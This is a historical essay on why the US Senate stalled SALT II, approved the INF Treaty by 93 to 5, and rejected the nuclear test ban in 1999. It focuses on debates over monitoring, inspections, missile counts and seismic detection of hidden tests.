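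Robinson also reported that the Soviets were developing a way to avoid transmission altogether. The missile would record its data on tape and drop the tape by parachute in a capsule that American officials called a "tape bucket". An official said the draft treaty did not specifically rule this out.

### Who could be persuaded

Undecided senators were likely to follow John Glenn of Ohio, a former astronaut and a Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee who had spent hundreds of hours on verification. Glenn wanted to support the treaty and agreed with the Joint Chiefs that it was a modest but useful step. But he thought the United States could not monitor Soviet missile tests well enough without its listening posts in Iran, and he said he would not vote for the treaty until the country could do so.

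Glenn planned to say so in April at a ceremony for a new Trident submarine, where Rosalynn Carter was also to speak. President Carter heard about it and telephoned him. After half an hour, Glenn agreed to cut a passage expressing very serious doubts about verification and three proposals for improving it. Mrs Carter then assured the audience that any treaty her husband signed would be verifiable. The president's staff complained that Glenn was proposing bargaining terms while Carter was still negotiating.

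The proposals came up again in July. Glenn wanted the Soviets to stop encoding telemetry; if they refused, the United States might encode the same kinds of data. He also wanted the administration to tell Congress whenever it took a complaint to the Standing Consultative Commission, and Moscow to announce every ICBM test in advance so that American planes, ships and satellites could be in position. The announcements would have replaced some of the warning lost in Iran. The United States already announced its own tests, mainly because they crossed international waters, but State Department aides expected the Soviets to refuse.

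Joseph Biden, another Democrat on the committee, predicted in July that verification would be "the cutting issue" in the committee and on the floor. He then read the Intelligence Committee's secret 14-volume study and concluded that the treaty was verifiable.

Howard Baker, the Senate's Republican leader, said in April that he was "leaning against" the treaty and that nobody could legitimately call it verifiable. By the autumn he was also running for president, and he wanted the Senate to judge the treaty as part of the whole relationship with Moscow. In July, Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, asked for the memos and cables between the negotiators and the Joint Chiefs. These would show what military advice the administration had received, which better satellites could not have revealed.

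They would not have answered most of what Garn said in his Imprimis talk either. He complained that Carter had proposed in 1977 to limit the Soviets to 150 SS-18s and had then accepted 308, while the United States could have no missiles of that size at all. At ten warheads each, the 308 SS-18s could carry 3,080. He also objected to the 600-kilometre limit on cruise missiles launched from land or sea, which he thought hurt the United States more because of its geography. Garn did believe the treaty was unverifiable. But he objected to the SS-18s because the treaty permitted them, and their large silos are among the easiest things for a satellite to count.

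By the end of July, senators who had studied verification were growing less worried about it. *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate* (Marsh, 1979) reported that James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, had joined Biden in finding the treaty verifiable. Barry Goldwater, the Republican vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, had also found it verifiable and said his knowledge of electronics had helped convince him, though he still intended to vote against the treaty.

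Malcolm Toon, the ambassador to Moscow, also changed his mind. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979) records him telling senators that he had not endorsed the treaty's verification in June because of the loss of the Iranian posts. After briefings in Washington, he was satisfied that any violation large enough to affect the strategic balance would be detected. Toon worked for Carter, so his change of mind is weaker evidence than Goldwater's, which gained the administration nothing.

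The Intelligence Committee's findings in October were mixed but fairly reassuring. By then much of the argument had moved to military spending. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, wanted real annual increases of 4 to 5 percent in the defence budget in return for his vote, whatever happened in Turkey.

### The committee votes and the invasion of Afghanistan

Glenn took two of his proposals to the Foreign Relations Committee in closed session on October 25. One would have required the Soviets to agree not to impede American monitoring of telemetry, and the other would have required them to announce ICBM tests inside their own borders. The committee rejected both, the second by 10 votes to 5. *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd* (Guidry, 1979) reports that the administration regarded such changes as "killer amendments" that would sink the treaty by forcing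 a new negotiation with Moscow. Glenn said he was disappointed but might still vote for the treaty that year if the United States rebuilt its monitoring in time.

Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the Democratic majority leader, endorsed the treaty the same day, after Carter promised in writing to press ahead with new weapons. Byrd's constituents were sending him letters and petitions against the treaty, according to the Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty*.

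The treaty had reluctant supporters on the left too. George McGovern of South Dakota thought it did too little to reduce weapons. According to FAS's *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979), he told the committee he would vote for the treaty only if the Senate attached his declaration on the aims of the next one. The committee accepted the declaration unanimously.

On November 9 the Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty 9 to 6, with Glenn, another Democrat and four Republicans voting against it. That was 60 percent in favor, less than the two-thirds the treaty would need on the floor. In December the Armed Services Committee voted 10 to 0, with seven members abstaining, to adopt a report that called the treaty, as it stood, contrary to American security interests.

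Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan a few days later. On January 3, 1980, Carter asked Byrd to delay the floor debate. Ronald Reagan, who had criticized SALT II during his campaign, defeated Carter that November, and the Senate never voted on the treaty.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan explains why the treaty left the Senate when it did, since nothing about American monitoring changed over Christmas 1979. But in October, before the invasion, even the treaty's supporters thought it was in serious trouble, and one Senate source told Guidry that the floor vote was "too close to call".

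The military balance explains more of that trouble than verification does. Goldwater still objected to the balance after good news about monitoring, and Nunn's condition for supporting the treaty had nothing to do with Soviet cheating. Kupperman, who thought SALT II unverifiable, wrote that a bad agreement "does not cease to be a bad agreement by being wholly verifiable". An unnamed senator whose vote the administration was counting on told Robinson much the same thing.

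Verification mattered most to the undecided senators. The treaty needed 67 votes, so a few of them could have decided the outcome, and they were expected to follow Glenn. The treaty lost a Democratic vote in committee because of his doubts, and it might have lost several on the floor. If the American monitoring posts in Iran had stayed open, Carter would probably have had Glenn's support by the autumn. But he would still have needed Nunn's, and he would still have faced the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

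## Why did the INF Treaty pass by 93 votes to 5?

Eight years after the Senate stopped considering SALT II, President Reagan submitted a treaty that would put American inspectors inside the Soviet Union. He and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had signed it in Washington on December 8, 1987, and the Senate consented on May 27, 1988. Only five senators voted no, although even optimistic supporters had expected about ten votes against it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. The treaty passed even though American intelligence agencies' estimates of the number of Soviet missiles differed by hundreds, and the administration admitted that some could stay hidden.

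### A ban instead of a ceiling

The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and required both countries to destroy all those they had. NATO worried most about the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile that carried three warheads and could hit Western Europe from Soviet territory. The United States began deploying Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe in 1983. A Congressional Quarterly summary in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988), a file of documents and press cuttings, lists 1,836 Soviet missiles and 859 American ones to be destroyed. Senate staff estimated that the Soviets would withdraw 1,667 warheads from front-line service and the Americans 429.

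Until the summer of 1987, Moscow wanted each side to keep 100 warheads, enough for 33 SS-20s. As Dewey pointed out that August, analysts who spotted an SS-20 under such a limit would have had to work out whether it was permitted. To show that it wasn't, they would have needed to locate 33 others at about the same time, even though the missiles could move at night and be parked under a roof. Under a total ban, a single confirmed SS-20 would prove a violation.

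The treaty also banned production and flight tests, so a legal force could not serve as cover for a secret one. But a ban does not help find the first hidden missile, and this one took full effect only after three years, when the last legal missile was gone. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, said in December 1987 that the planned START treaty would need wider inspections, including visits to suspect sites, because it would limit missiles instead of banning them.

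### What the inspectors could see

Each government first declared its missiles and the sites where it had made, repaired, tested, deployed or stored them. The Soviets listed 128 sites and the Americans 30. Thirty days after the treaty took effect, inspectors could begin baseline inspections, visiting the other side's sites to check its declaration. The Americans could also visit Soviet missile sites in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

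Inspectors then watched the missiles being destroyed. Each side had 18 months to destroy those with ranges under 1,000 kilometres and three years for the rest. The treaty specified the methods in detail. For example, crews had to cut each American cruise missile in half, separating the wing section from the tail. A country could also dispose of up to 100 missiles by launching them, but it could not encode their telemetry, since that might have let it test a new missile while pretending to discard an old one. When a site had no missiles left, inspectors returned for a close-out inspection. The Soviets destroyed their last declared SS-20 at Kapustin Yar in May 1991. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) records that the American and Soviet team chiefs signed the inspection report there together.

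The treaty allowed each side to make short-notice visits for 13 years, up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. A team flew to an agreed entry point before naming the site it wanted to see, and the host then had nine hours to get it there.

For the same 13 years, up to 30 American inspectors could live beside the missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, and check what came out of its gates. The plant had assembled SS-20s and still assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. Parts of the two missiles were very similar, so a banned missile might have left the factory disguised as a legal one. Soviet inspectors could do the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had built Pershing IIs.

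Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, worked on the equipment for the gates. In their design, sensors would weigh and measure each vehicle, and inspectors would X-ray the cargo of any vehicle large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile. The Soviets had to be able to read the data to be sure that the equipment was not spying on them, and the Americans had to know that nobody had forged the data. Sandia's solution sent the readings unencrypted, followed by a short code calculated from all of them with a secret key. The Americans could repeat the calculation, and the codes would not match if anyone had altered a reading.

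Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, explains that the gate inspectors checked only the output of declared factories, while satellites looked for secret activity. He therefore does not count Russia's later breach with a banned cruise missile against the inspectors. Six times a year for the first three years, the Americans could also require the Soviets to display the missiles and launchers at an SS-25 base, so that analysts could check satellite images for SS-20s.

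None of these provisions let inspectors search an undeclared site. Washington had earlier sought short-notice inspections at all facilities, but Dewey reports that it narrowed this demand to a set of declared facilities in August 1987. Nitze said that only inspections "anytime, anywhere", with no right of refusal, offered any hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles. The largest gap in the system was partly an American choice, because the administration did not want to give Soviet inspectors such access in the United States.

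### How many SS-20s were there?

The Soviets said they had 650 SS-20s. In February 1988, Peter Samuel of the New York City Tribune published rival American estimates, which he attributed to unnamed sources. The story is in the CIA file.

| Source of the count | SS-20 missiles |
|---|---|
| CIA and State Department, 1987 | 550 to 600 |
| Soviet declaration | 650 |
| CIA and State Department, after the declaration | 700 |
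| Draft National Intelligence Estimate | 950 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 1,000 to 1,200 |

The estimates could differ so much because, as Dewey explained, satellites photographed missile canisters and garages, not the missiles themselves. Analysts also had to guess how many spare missiles the Soviets kept for each launcher, and guesses ran from one to five. Dewey used a figure of 440 launchers, which makes 880 missiles if each launcher had one spare. Samuel reported that the Pentagon assumed another 200 to 300 in storage, which brings the total to between 1,080 and 1,180, within the Defense Intelligence Agency's range. Much of the dispute was therefore probably about spares that nobody had seen. According to Hafemeister, the Soviets eventually destroyed 654 missiles and 509 launchers, which works out to fewer than one spare for every three launchers.

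Jesse Helms, then the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, cited Defense Intelligence Agency data to argue that Moscow might be hiding up to 300 SS-20 missiles. He suggested that the "books have been cooked" at the other agencies, according to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988). William Webster, the director of central intelligence, confirmed that Helms's material was substantively accurate. But he warned that it was not enough by itself to judge whether the treaty could be monitored, according to *Ratifications of I.N.F. pact begin* (The Press, 1988).

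Samuel also reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had pressed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower the agency's estimate, and that he had refused. The story relied on an anonymous official, but if it is true, Helms had some reason to suspect political pressure.

A hidden force of 300 SS-20s could have carried 900 warheads, more than twice as many as the United States was withdrawing, so the administration could not dismiss the problem as small. Instead it argued, as Nitze had in his December speech, that hidden missiles would lose their military value. Nitze told senators that the Soviets could keep such a force only "with steadily decreasing reliability", and Carlucci agreed.

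Critics thought the SS-25 weakened Nitze's argument. Reason's *Trust But Verify* argued that the Soviets could store SS-20s in SS-25 sheds, which were only three metres longer, and noted that observers had already seen the SS-20 system in SS-25 deployment areas. Crews at those bases would have had experience with a similar missile. Opening the bases to satellite observation would have made hiding SS-20s there riskier, but only for three years. The ban on flight tests had no time limit, so the objection weakens Nitze's point about reliability less than his claim that the Soviets could not train troops.

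The Soviets declared more missiles than the CIA had estimated at the time, which was some evidence that the declaration was honest. A government planning to hide missiles had little reason to admit to more than the CIA had counted, unless it knew that another agency's count was higher still. The White House's 1993 report on Soviet compliance, which Hafemeister reproduces in part, lists several INF violations but no hidden SS-20 force.

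The Senate Intelligence Committee devoted 48 of the 206 meetings and hearings it recorded in 1987 and 1988 to the INF Treaty, according to its *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence, United States Senate* (1989). Intelligence officials testified about Soviet incentives to cheat, and the Defense Department testified about how much cheating would matter militarily. The committee put its conclusions in a 350-page classified report, and the public 1989 report gives no estimate of hidden missiles. But the committee clearly wanted better monitoring, since it obtained a promise of money for more intelligence collection and pressed for firmer inspection rights at Votkinsk.

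### The delay in May 1988

By early May, Washington had a list of nine unresolved differences with the Soviets over verification, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *US, Soviets debate what they agreed to on INF*. One was whether inspectors could enter every building at a site. The Intelligence Committee also wanted to be sure that Americans at Votkinsk could inspect SS-25s leaving the plant. Otherwise, the Soviets could have shipped SS-20s as SS-25s, which the gate inspectors were there to prevent.

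The Los Angeles Times' *Key Senate Democrats Want 4 INF Pact Issues Clarified Before Ratification Vote* reported that David Boren, the Democrat who chaired the Intelligence Committee, also wanted an agreed definition of a weapons delivery vehicle. He questioned whether the United States could verify the ban on "futuristic weapons", meaning missiles of the forbidden ranges with payloads unlike those of existing weapons.

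Boren and William Cohen, the committee's senior Republican, left a closed meeting unsatisfied with the administration's assurances and recommended a delay. Robert Byrd, the Democratic majority leader, put the treaty "on the back burner". Reagan was due in Moscow at the end of the month and wanted to complete the treaty there, so the timing gave the senators leverage.

After two days of talks in Geneva with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that they had settled all the verification issues (The Harvard Crimson, *Schultz, Soviet Agree on Verification*). Members of the Intelligence Committee had worked with administration officials to draft the American negotiating statement on inspections. Shultz and his negotiators then spent several hours at the Capitol going over the results (Los Angeles Times, *Way Clear for Final Senate Debate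 on INF Pact*), and Byrd cleared the Senate's schedule for the debate.

John Glenn's monitoring proposals for SALT II had failed in committee, but in 1988 senators got firmer inspection rights from Moscow without amending the INF Treaty. The summit deadline helped them, and their requests concerned the details of inspections that the Soviets had already accepted in principle.

### What the opponents wanted

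Helms had several objections besides the missile count. He complained that the treaty did not require either side to destroy its nuclear warheads, which the Soviets might attach to long-range missiles. Carlucci, who took missile models to the Foreign Relations Committee to show what would be scrapped, replied that destroying the nuclear material was virtually impossible and that the United States had its own reasons to keep it. He added that the Soviets could not put SS-20 parts on other missiles without some redesign and testing. Helms also claimed that Gorbachev lacked the authority to sign the treaty because he was a Communist Party official and not a member of the government.

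General Bernard Rogers, a former NATO commander, objected to what the United States was giving up, which perfect verification would not have changed. In an article in the CIA's *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988), another declassified file, he argued that NATO needed missiles in Europe that could reliably hit targets deep inside the Soviet Union. He wrote that NATO's conventional forces could fight for less than two weeks before running short of ammunition and replacements. He thought NATO had needed the new American missiles even without the SS-20.

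On the Senate floor, opponents proposed amendments to delay the treaty until the president certified various things. Supporters killed these amendments with motions to table, which avoid a direct vote on the proposal. The results below come from Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 572* (1988) and its records of votes 566, 570 and 571, except for the last row, which comes from the Los Angeles Times.

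| Proposal | Sponsor | Against | For |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the Soviets comply with the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences | Symms | 85 | 11 |
| Wait until the Soviets comply with SALT II | Symms | 89 | 8 |
| Wait until NATO has supplies for 15 days of conventional defence | Humphrey | 73 | 8 |
| Wait until the president certifies the accuracy of the Soviet SS-20 count | Helms | 81 | 13 |
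| Soften the Senate's claim to control how presidents interpret the treaty (two votes) | Specter | 67 and 64 | 30 and 33 |

Of these proposals, only Helms's amendment on the SS-20 count concerned whether the United States could verify this treaty, and it got 13 votes. Four days later, only five senators voted against the treaty and two did not vote, so at least six of those 13 must have voted for it.

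Arlen Specter's amendments, which concerned presidential power, attracted more than twice as much support. The administration had reinterpreted the 1972 missile defence treaty to permit tests of Reagan's "Star Wars" system. Democrats responded by amending the resolution of ratification to bar a president from changing the Senate's understanding of the INF Treaty without the Senate's approval.

Some critics were also looking ahead to START. A congressional aide told the Christian Science Monitor that "the right wing ought to be trying to kill START through INF", though conservatives denied wanting to stop the START talks outright. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary who supported the INF Treaty, warned against using its verification measures as a precedent for more ambitious agreements. A senator who shared his worry could find a hard fight over INF inspections useful even if the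 treaty was certain to pass.

### Why the margin was so wide

The inspections won over some opponents of SALT II. Edward Rowny, the general who had called that treaty's telemetry rule a "Catch 22", surprised several senators by campaigning for the INF Treaty. In his memoir for the US Army Corps of Engineers, he said he had always favoured agreements that were equal and verifiable, and he named on-site inspection as one reason he could accept this one. But inspectors could visit only declared sites, so they could not establish whether SS-20s were hidden elsewhere. Nitze's argument that hidden missiles would lose their value is therefore also part of the explanation for the vote.

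Nitze's argument probably reassured senators, though Harold Brown's version of it had not been enough to save SALT II. It was more convincing in 1988 because the INF Treaty banned SS-20s entirely, so the Soviets could not use legal tests to keep a secret force reliable. The opponents also weakened their own case by complaining that the Soviets could legally aim SS-25s at the targets the SS-20s had covered. If they were right, the treaty removed less of the threat than its supporters claimed, but Moscow would also have gained less by hiding SS-20s.

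The terms also favoured the United States. The Soviets gave up nearly four front-line warheads for every American one, whereas opponents of SALT II could complain that its limits favoured Moscow. European allies wanted the treaty, and five former defense secretaries endorsed it, including Brown and Reagan's first defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger.

Reagan's backing mattered most among Republicans. He had repeatedly accused Moscow of violating earlier treaties, so opponents could not easily portray him as naive about Soviet cheating. Republicans wanted an arms treaty in an election year to show that "peace through strength" had worked, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2012), and Democrats wanted the treaty too. Howard Baker, who as Republican leader in 1979 had said that nobody could legitimately call SALT II verifiable, was now Reagan's chief of staff.

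Some Republicans had needed persuading. A White House note in the Reagan Library recorded more Senate opposition than expected and named Pete Wilson, Warren Rudman, Ernest Hollings and Malcolm Wallop as senators with misgivings. Of those four, only Hollings, a Democrat, and Wallop, a Republican, voted no. The other three votes against the treaty came from Helms, Steve Symms and Gordon Humphrey.

With 98 senators voting, the treaty needed 66 votes. Democrats held 54 seats and Hollings was the only one to vote against it, so it needed at most 15 Republican votes. It got at least 40. A Democratic president might well have won 15 Republican votes for the same treaty, given the inspections and the lopsided cuts, but he seems much less likely to have won 40. Political scientists have since studied whether hawkish presidents have this advantage more generally.

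## Why did the Senate reject the nuclear test ban in 1999?

On October 13, 1999, eleven years after the INF vote, the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty by a vote of 48 to 51. The treaty would have outlawed every nuclear explosion, however small, which made it harder to monitor than a missile treaty. A satellite can photograph a silo, but analysts usually have to recognize an underground test from ground vibrations hundreds or thousands of miles from the site. American officials had already argued about such vibrations for much of the 1980s because of an earlier, much looser limit on testing.

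### How a legal test could look like a violation

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set that limit at 150 kilotons. A kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kilotons. Both governments said they would respect the limit, but the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990. President Reagan charged that Moscow had probably broken the limit, a claim that depended on converting seismic readings into yields.

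Analysts usually measure the size of a seismic event by its body-wave magnitude, written mb. They take the logarithm of the height of the first waves to arrive, then correct for distance and depth. An increase of one unit means ten times as much ground motion. According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), readings of the same event from different stations can differ by a full unit or more before further corrections, so analysts average readings from many stations.

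Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude by fitting a line through explosions whose yields they already know. Each test site needs its own line. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives one for Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, and one for Nevada, with the yield Y in kilotons. The table shows the yield from each line for a magnitude of 5.7.

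| Step | Semipalatinsk | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y |
| Subtract the constant from 5.7 | 1.25 | 1.78 |
| Divide by the slope to get log Y | 1.67 | 2.20 |
| Yield | About 46 kilotons | About 158 kilotons |

A Soviet test at less than a third of the 150-kiloton limit would look like a violation to anyone who used the Nevada formula. A test at exactly the limit would have a seismic magnitude of about 6.08, which that formula converts to roughly 470 kilotons. Published formulas differ slightly. The National Research Council's pair converts a magnitude of 5.7 to 42 kilotons at Semipalatinsk and 134 in Nevada.

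The sites differ because of the rock beneath them. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Executive Summary* (1988), from a study of seismic monitoring for Congress, explains that the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and transmits seismic waves strongly. American analysts disagreed about how much to correct for this difference, and an error of only a tenth of a magnitude unit makes a 150-kiloton Soviet test look like one of about 200 kilotons.

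Yield estimates still had random error after the right correction. Officials usually described American estimates as good to within a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons probably had a true yield between 75 and 300. If a country tests often at the limit, about half of those tests will measure above it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about the same number appeared to exceed the limit.

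The study also argued that a cheater could not exploit this error. A government planning a 200-kiloton test cannot know in advance whether the reading will be low or high, and each further test raises the chance that at least one will look like a clear violation.

The remedy was to measure some explosions directly. In one method, called CORRTEX, technicians lower a cable down a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. In 1988 each country let the other's experts measure a test at its own site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these joint experiments with leading to the treaty's ratification in December 1990. A new protocol provided for direct measurements and for seismic monitoring of any test planned above 50 kilotons. Better measurements could settle this dispute because it was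 about whether particular explosions exceeded a yield limit, which the next treaty lowered to zero.

### A ban with no threshold

The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in September 1996, four years after its last nuclear test. The treaty was permanent and could take effect only after 44 named countries with nuclear reactors had ratified it. By October 1999, only 26 of them had.

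The test ban treaty did not define "nuclear explosion." John Holum, a senior State Department official, told senators that a technical definition would have been extremely difficult to negotiate and possibly counterproductive. The Clinton administration interpreted the treaty as banning any nuclear yield. Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican who led much of the opposition, warned that another government might interpret it more loosely and continue hydronuclear tests, which can release less energy than four pounds of ordinary explosive. Stephen Ledogar, the chief American negotiator, testified that Russia had agreed to give up those tests as well, but nobody could have checked from a distance whether it did.

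The treaty's monitoring network, the International Monitoring System, was to have about 320 stations in 90 countries, including 31 in Russia. Most would detect seismic waves, and others would detect sound in the oceans and the air, or radioactive particles. The network's data would add to what American intelligence already collected. But Richard Shelby of Alabama, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the network was eight to ten years from completion and that its data might "muddy the waters", making it harder for Washington to prove a violation with its own, better data.

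If a signal looked suspicious, a member country could ask for an on-site inspection. American negotiators had wanted inspections to go ahead automatically, but China objected, and the final text required approval from 30 of the 51 members of an executive council. Shelby pointed out that the United States could not put its own inspectors on the team for an inspection it had requested. He also worried that the evidence might vanish before inspectors arrived. On this point the test ban was much weaker than the INF Treaty, which had let American inspectors choose a declared site and get there within hours.

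### How small a test could be hidden?

A nuclear explosion tightly packed in hard rock is easy to detect. Ringdal (1989) found that a single array of seismometers in Norway could detect such a test at Semipalatinsk, 3,800 kilometres away, at 0.1 kilotons or less. So the argument in 1999 was mostly about tests that a government might try to hide.

The best-known method of hiding a test is decoupling. Setting off the bomb in a large enough underground cavity spreads the pressure over a wide area of wall, so the rock flexes instead of cracking and much less energy escapes as seismic waves. Kyl told the Senate that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 70. In the Congressional Record (1999) for October 8, he calculated that a hidden 1,000-ton test would look like an open test of 14 tons. He added that the network was designed to detect tests above 1,000 tons only if they were not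 concealed.

The factor of 70 was respectable, and a study by the Office of Technology Assessment had also used it, but for low-frequency waves. At high frequencies, which newer stations could record, the signal was probably reduced by a factor of only 7 to 10. The study's conclusions also depended heavily on the size of the test.

| Yield | Could a test be hidden? (1988 study) |
|---|---|
| Above 10 kilotons | No credible method |
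| From 1 or 2 to 10 kilotons | Possibly, in a large cavity in salt; monitors would need stations inside the country and rules for big industrial blasts |
| Below 1 or 2 kilotons | Possibly, in granite and other rock as well; a dense network might detect the test without identifying it |

The Semipalatinsk formula shows why. Dividing a signal by 70 lowers its magnitude by about 1.85, so a five-kiloton test would fall from about 5.0 to 3.1, and a one-kiloton test from 4.45 to 2.6. Ringdal put the Norwegian array's detection threshold for the region at about 3.0 or lower, so the array might just have detected the five-kiloton test.

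Analysts would then have to identify what they had detected. Six former defence secretaries wrote to the Senate that a muffled test could be mistaken for an earthquake or a mining explosion. Their fear was reasonable. Industrial countries use about five million tons of chemical explosive a year, in blasts that include a few hundred larger than a kiloton. If all industrial blasts shook the ground efficiently, several an hour would register between magnitude 3 and 3.5, the range in which Khalturin and colleagues placed a muffled five-kiloton test.

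When Khalturin and colleagues compared this prediction with earthquake catalogues, they found that monitors detect only about a hundredth as many blasts as predicted. Mining engineers fire their charges in a rapid sequence to break rock, which usually lowers the magnitude by 1.5 to 2 units. Large industrial blasts still gave strong signals at a few sites, but the paper, published ten months before the Senate debate, suggested that a secret tester would have much less noise to hide in than many people had assumed.

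Decoupling also takes a great deal of digging. The former secretaries cited a 1966 American demonstration in a Mississippi salt dome. That test yielded only 0.38 kilotons and used a cavity left by a larger nuclear explosion. A government trying to keep its programme secret could not prepare the site that way.

Kyl raised the possibility that a country could tow a bomb out to sea on a barge and set it off there. Other governments would know that someone had tested, but they might never prove who, and better seismographs would not have solved that problem.

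### The same intelligence, opposite conclusions

In July 1997 the intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate on how well they could monitor the test ban over the next ten years. The estimate was secret, but Shelby said it was "not encouraging" and described several credible ways to evade detection. A few days before the debate, the Washington Post reported that Russia might be conducting very small nuclear tests at its Arctic site, and that the CIA could not measure the activity precisely enough to tell whether the explosions were nuclear.

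John Warner of Virginia, the Republican chairman of Armed Services, had just held a closed hearing with officials from the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and the weapons laboratories. In the Congressional Record (1999) for October 12, he said that they had described disturbing information from the previous 18 months, and that a revision of the 1997 estimate had begun but would not be finished until the next year. He could not reveal the information, so the public could not judge how disturbing it was, but the unfinished estimate was a good reason to put off a vote.

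William Cohen, Clinton's defence secretary, and General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had seen the same intelligence and still supported the treaty. Carl Levin, the senior Democrat on Armed Services, quoted Cohen's explanation to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Cohen admitted that the United States could not detect every concealed test, but said that "from a national security perspective, we do not need to", because it could detect testing on the scale that another country would need to undermine the American deterrent. Levin himself told the committee that the treaty could be "adequately effectively verified", combining the two official standards of adequate and effective verification.

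Bob Kerrey of Nebraska, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, agreed with Cohen. He said that tests small enough to escape notice could be only "marginally useful", and that the United States would detect the tests another country would need to develop advanced thermonuclear warheads. He based this partly on the deputy director of central intelligence's testimony the day before.

This was Harold Brown's old argument about SALT II, that cheating small enough to hide is too small to matter. Kyl agreed that effective verification meant detecting militarily significant cheating in time. But he counted any test as significant if it helped a country maintain its weapons or design better ones, so even a very small violation could matter. Warner went further and said that any new nuclear weapon, "regardless of its yield, is militarily significant to this Senator", a standard that no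 monitoring network could have met.

Kyl also said that American designers had generally proved new weapons with tests of 1 to 10 kilotons, and that other countries might learn enough from smaller ones. This concern applied mainly to Russia and China, which had the experience to benefit from a small test. Kyl argued that the treaty would not stop North Korea or Iran, citing 1997 testimony by George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, that a country could build a crude bomb without any nuclear tests. Kerrey had already argued that both countries would find it much harder to develop reliable strategic weapons without testing.

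Former secretary of state Henry Kissinger doubted that anyone could know how useful small tests would be in the future. "I do not know how they can be so sure of this," he wrote, given the pace of technological change. His point is hard to answer because Cohen and Kerrey were judging what a small test could achieve in 1999, and the treaty had no end date.

Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, thought the uncertainty on both sides favoured the treaty. He accepted that monitoring would miss some small tests and that nobody could guarantee the condition of American weapons. But India and Pakistan had started testing, and he thought the United States would keep more of its enormous lead in a world with less testing. He had asked Shelton privately whether loyalty to Clinton had influenced his support for the treaty. Shelton answered that he could always retire rather than state views he did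 not hold.

### Keeping weapons reliable without tests

The six former defense secretaries began their letter with what they called the treaty's "one dominant, inescapable result", a slow loss of confidence in American nuclear weapons. They waited until near the end to write that a ban on very low yields was impossible to verify. The six were James Schlesinger, Frank Carlucci, Donald Rumsfeld, Dick Cheney, Caspar Weinberger and Melvin Laird. Schlesinger, Carlucci and Weinberger had supported the INF Treaty, so these three did not oppose arms control in general.

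The opponents' argument about the reliability of American warheads would have applied even if every other country had obeyed the treaty. A warhead has thousands of parts. Its radioactive materials decay and change the materials around them, and designers had expected American warheads to last about 20 years. Before 1992, the weapons laboratories replaced old designs with new ones and tested them. According to a 1993 report by President George H. W. Bush, about a third of the designs fielded since 1958 had needed nuclear tests to fix problems that appeared after deployment. Under the treaty, engineers would have to rebuild old warheads with new materials and processes without nuclear tests, and the people who had designed and tested the originals would retire.

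Kyl also argued that the United States might need tests to make its weapons safer. Only one of the nine weapon types in the stockpile had all six available safety features, such as explosives that resist accidental detonation, and he said that adding the missing features to the others would often require tests. Cohen had made a similar argument in 1993, when he was a senator and opposed a halt to testing. He now said that safer weapons had replaced the ones that had worried him, but Kyl disputed this.

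The administration answered with the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which would use computer simulations and experiments without a nuclear yield to find and fix defects. Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on Foreign Relations, said the program would cost $45 billion over ten years, and that officials had already certified the weapons three years in a row without a test. He thought it absurd to suppose that an enemy would attack because a few of 6,000 warheads might fail. Thirty-two Nobel laureates in physics wrote in support of the treaty.

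The directors of the three weapons laboratories were more guarded. They told Levin that they were "onboard" if Congress funded the programme well and wrote Clinton's six promised safeguards into the resolution. But one of them, Paul Robinson of Sandia, said that "to forego testing is to live with uncertainty". Warner reported estimates of 5 to 20 years before the new methods could fully replace tests. Both sides quoted the directors, and could fairly do so, because the directors expected the programme to work but could not yet show that it would.

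Both objections applied to the decision to ban tests of every yield. If the treaty had allowed tests below about a kiloton, monitoring would have been easier, because the hardest tests to detect would have been legal. American scientists could also have continued their own small experiments. Robinson feared that the United States would obey a zero limit strictly while others tested just below the level of detection.

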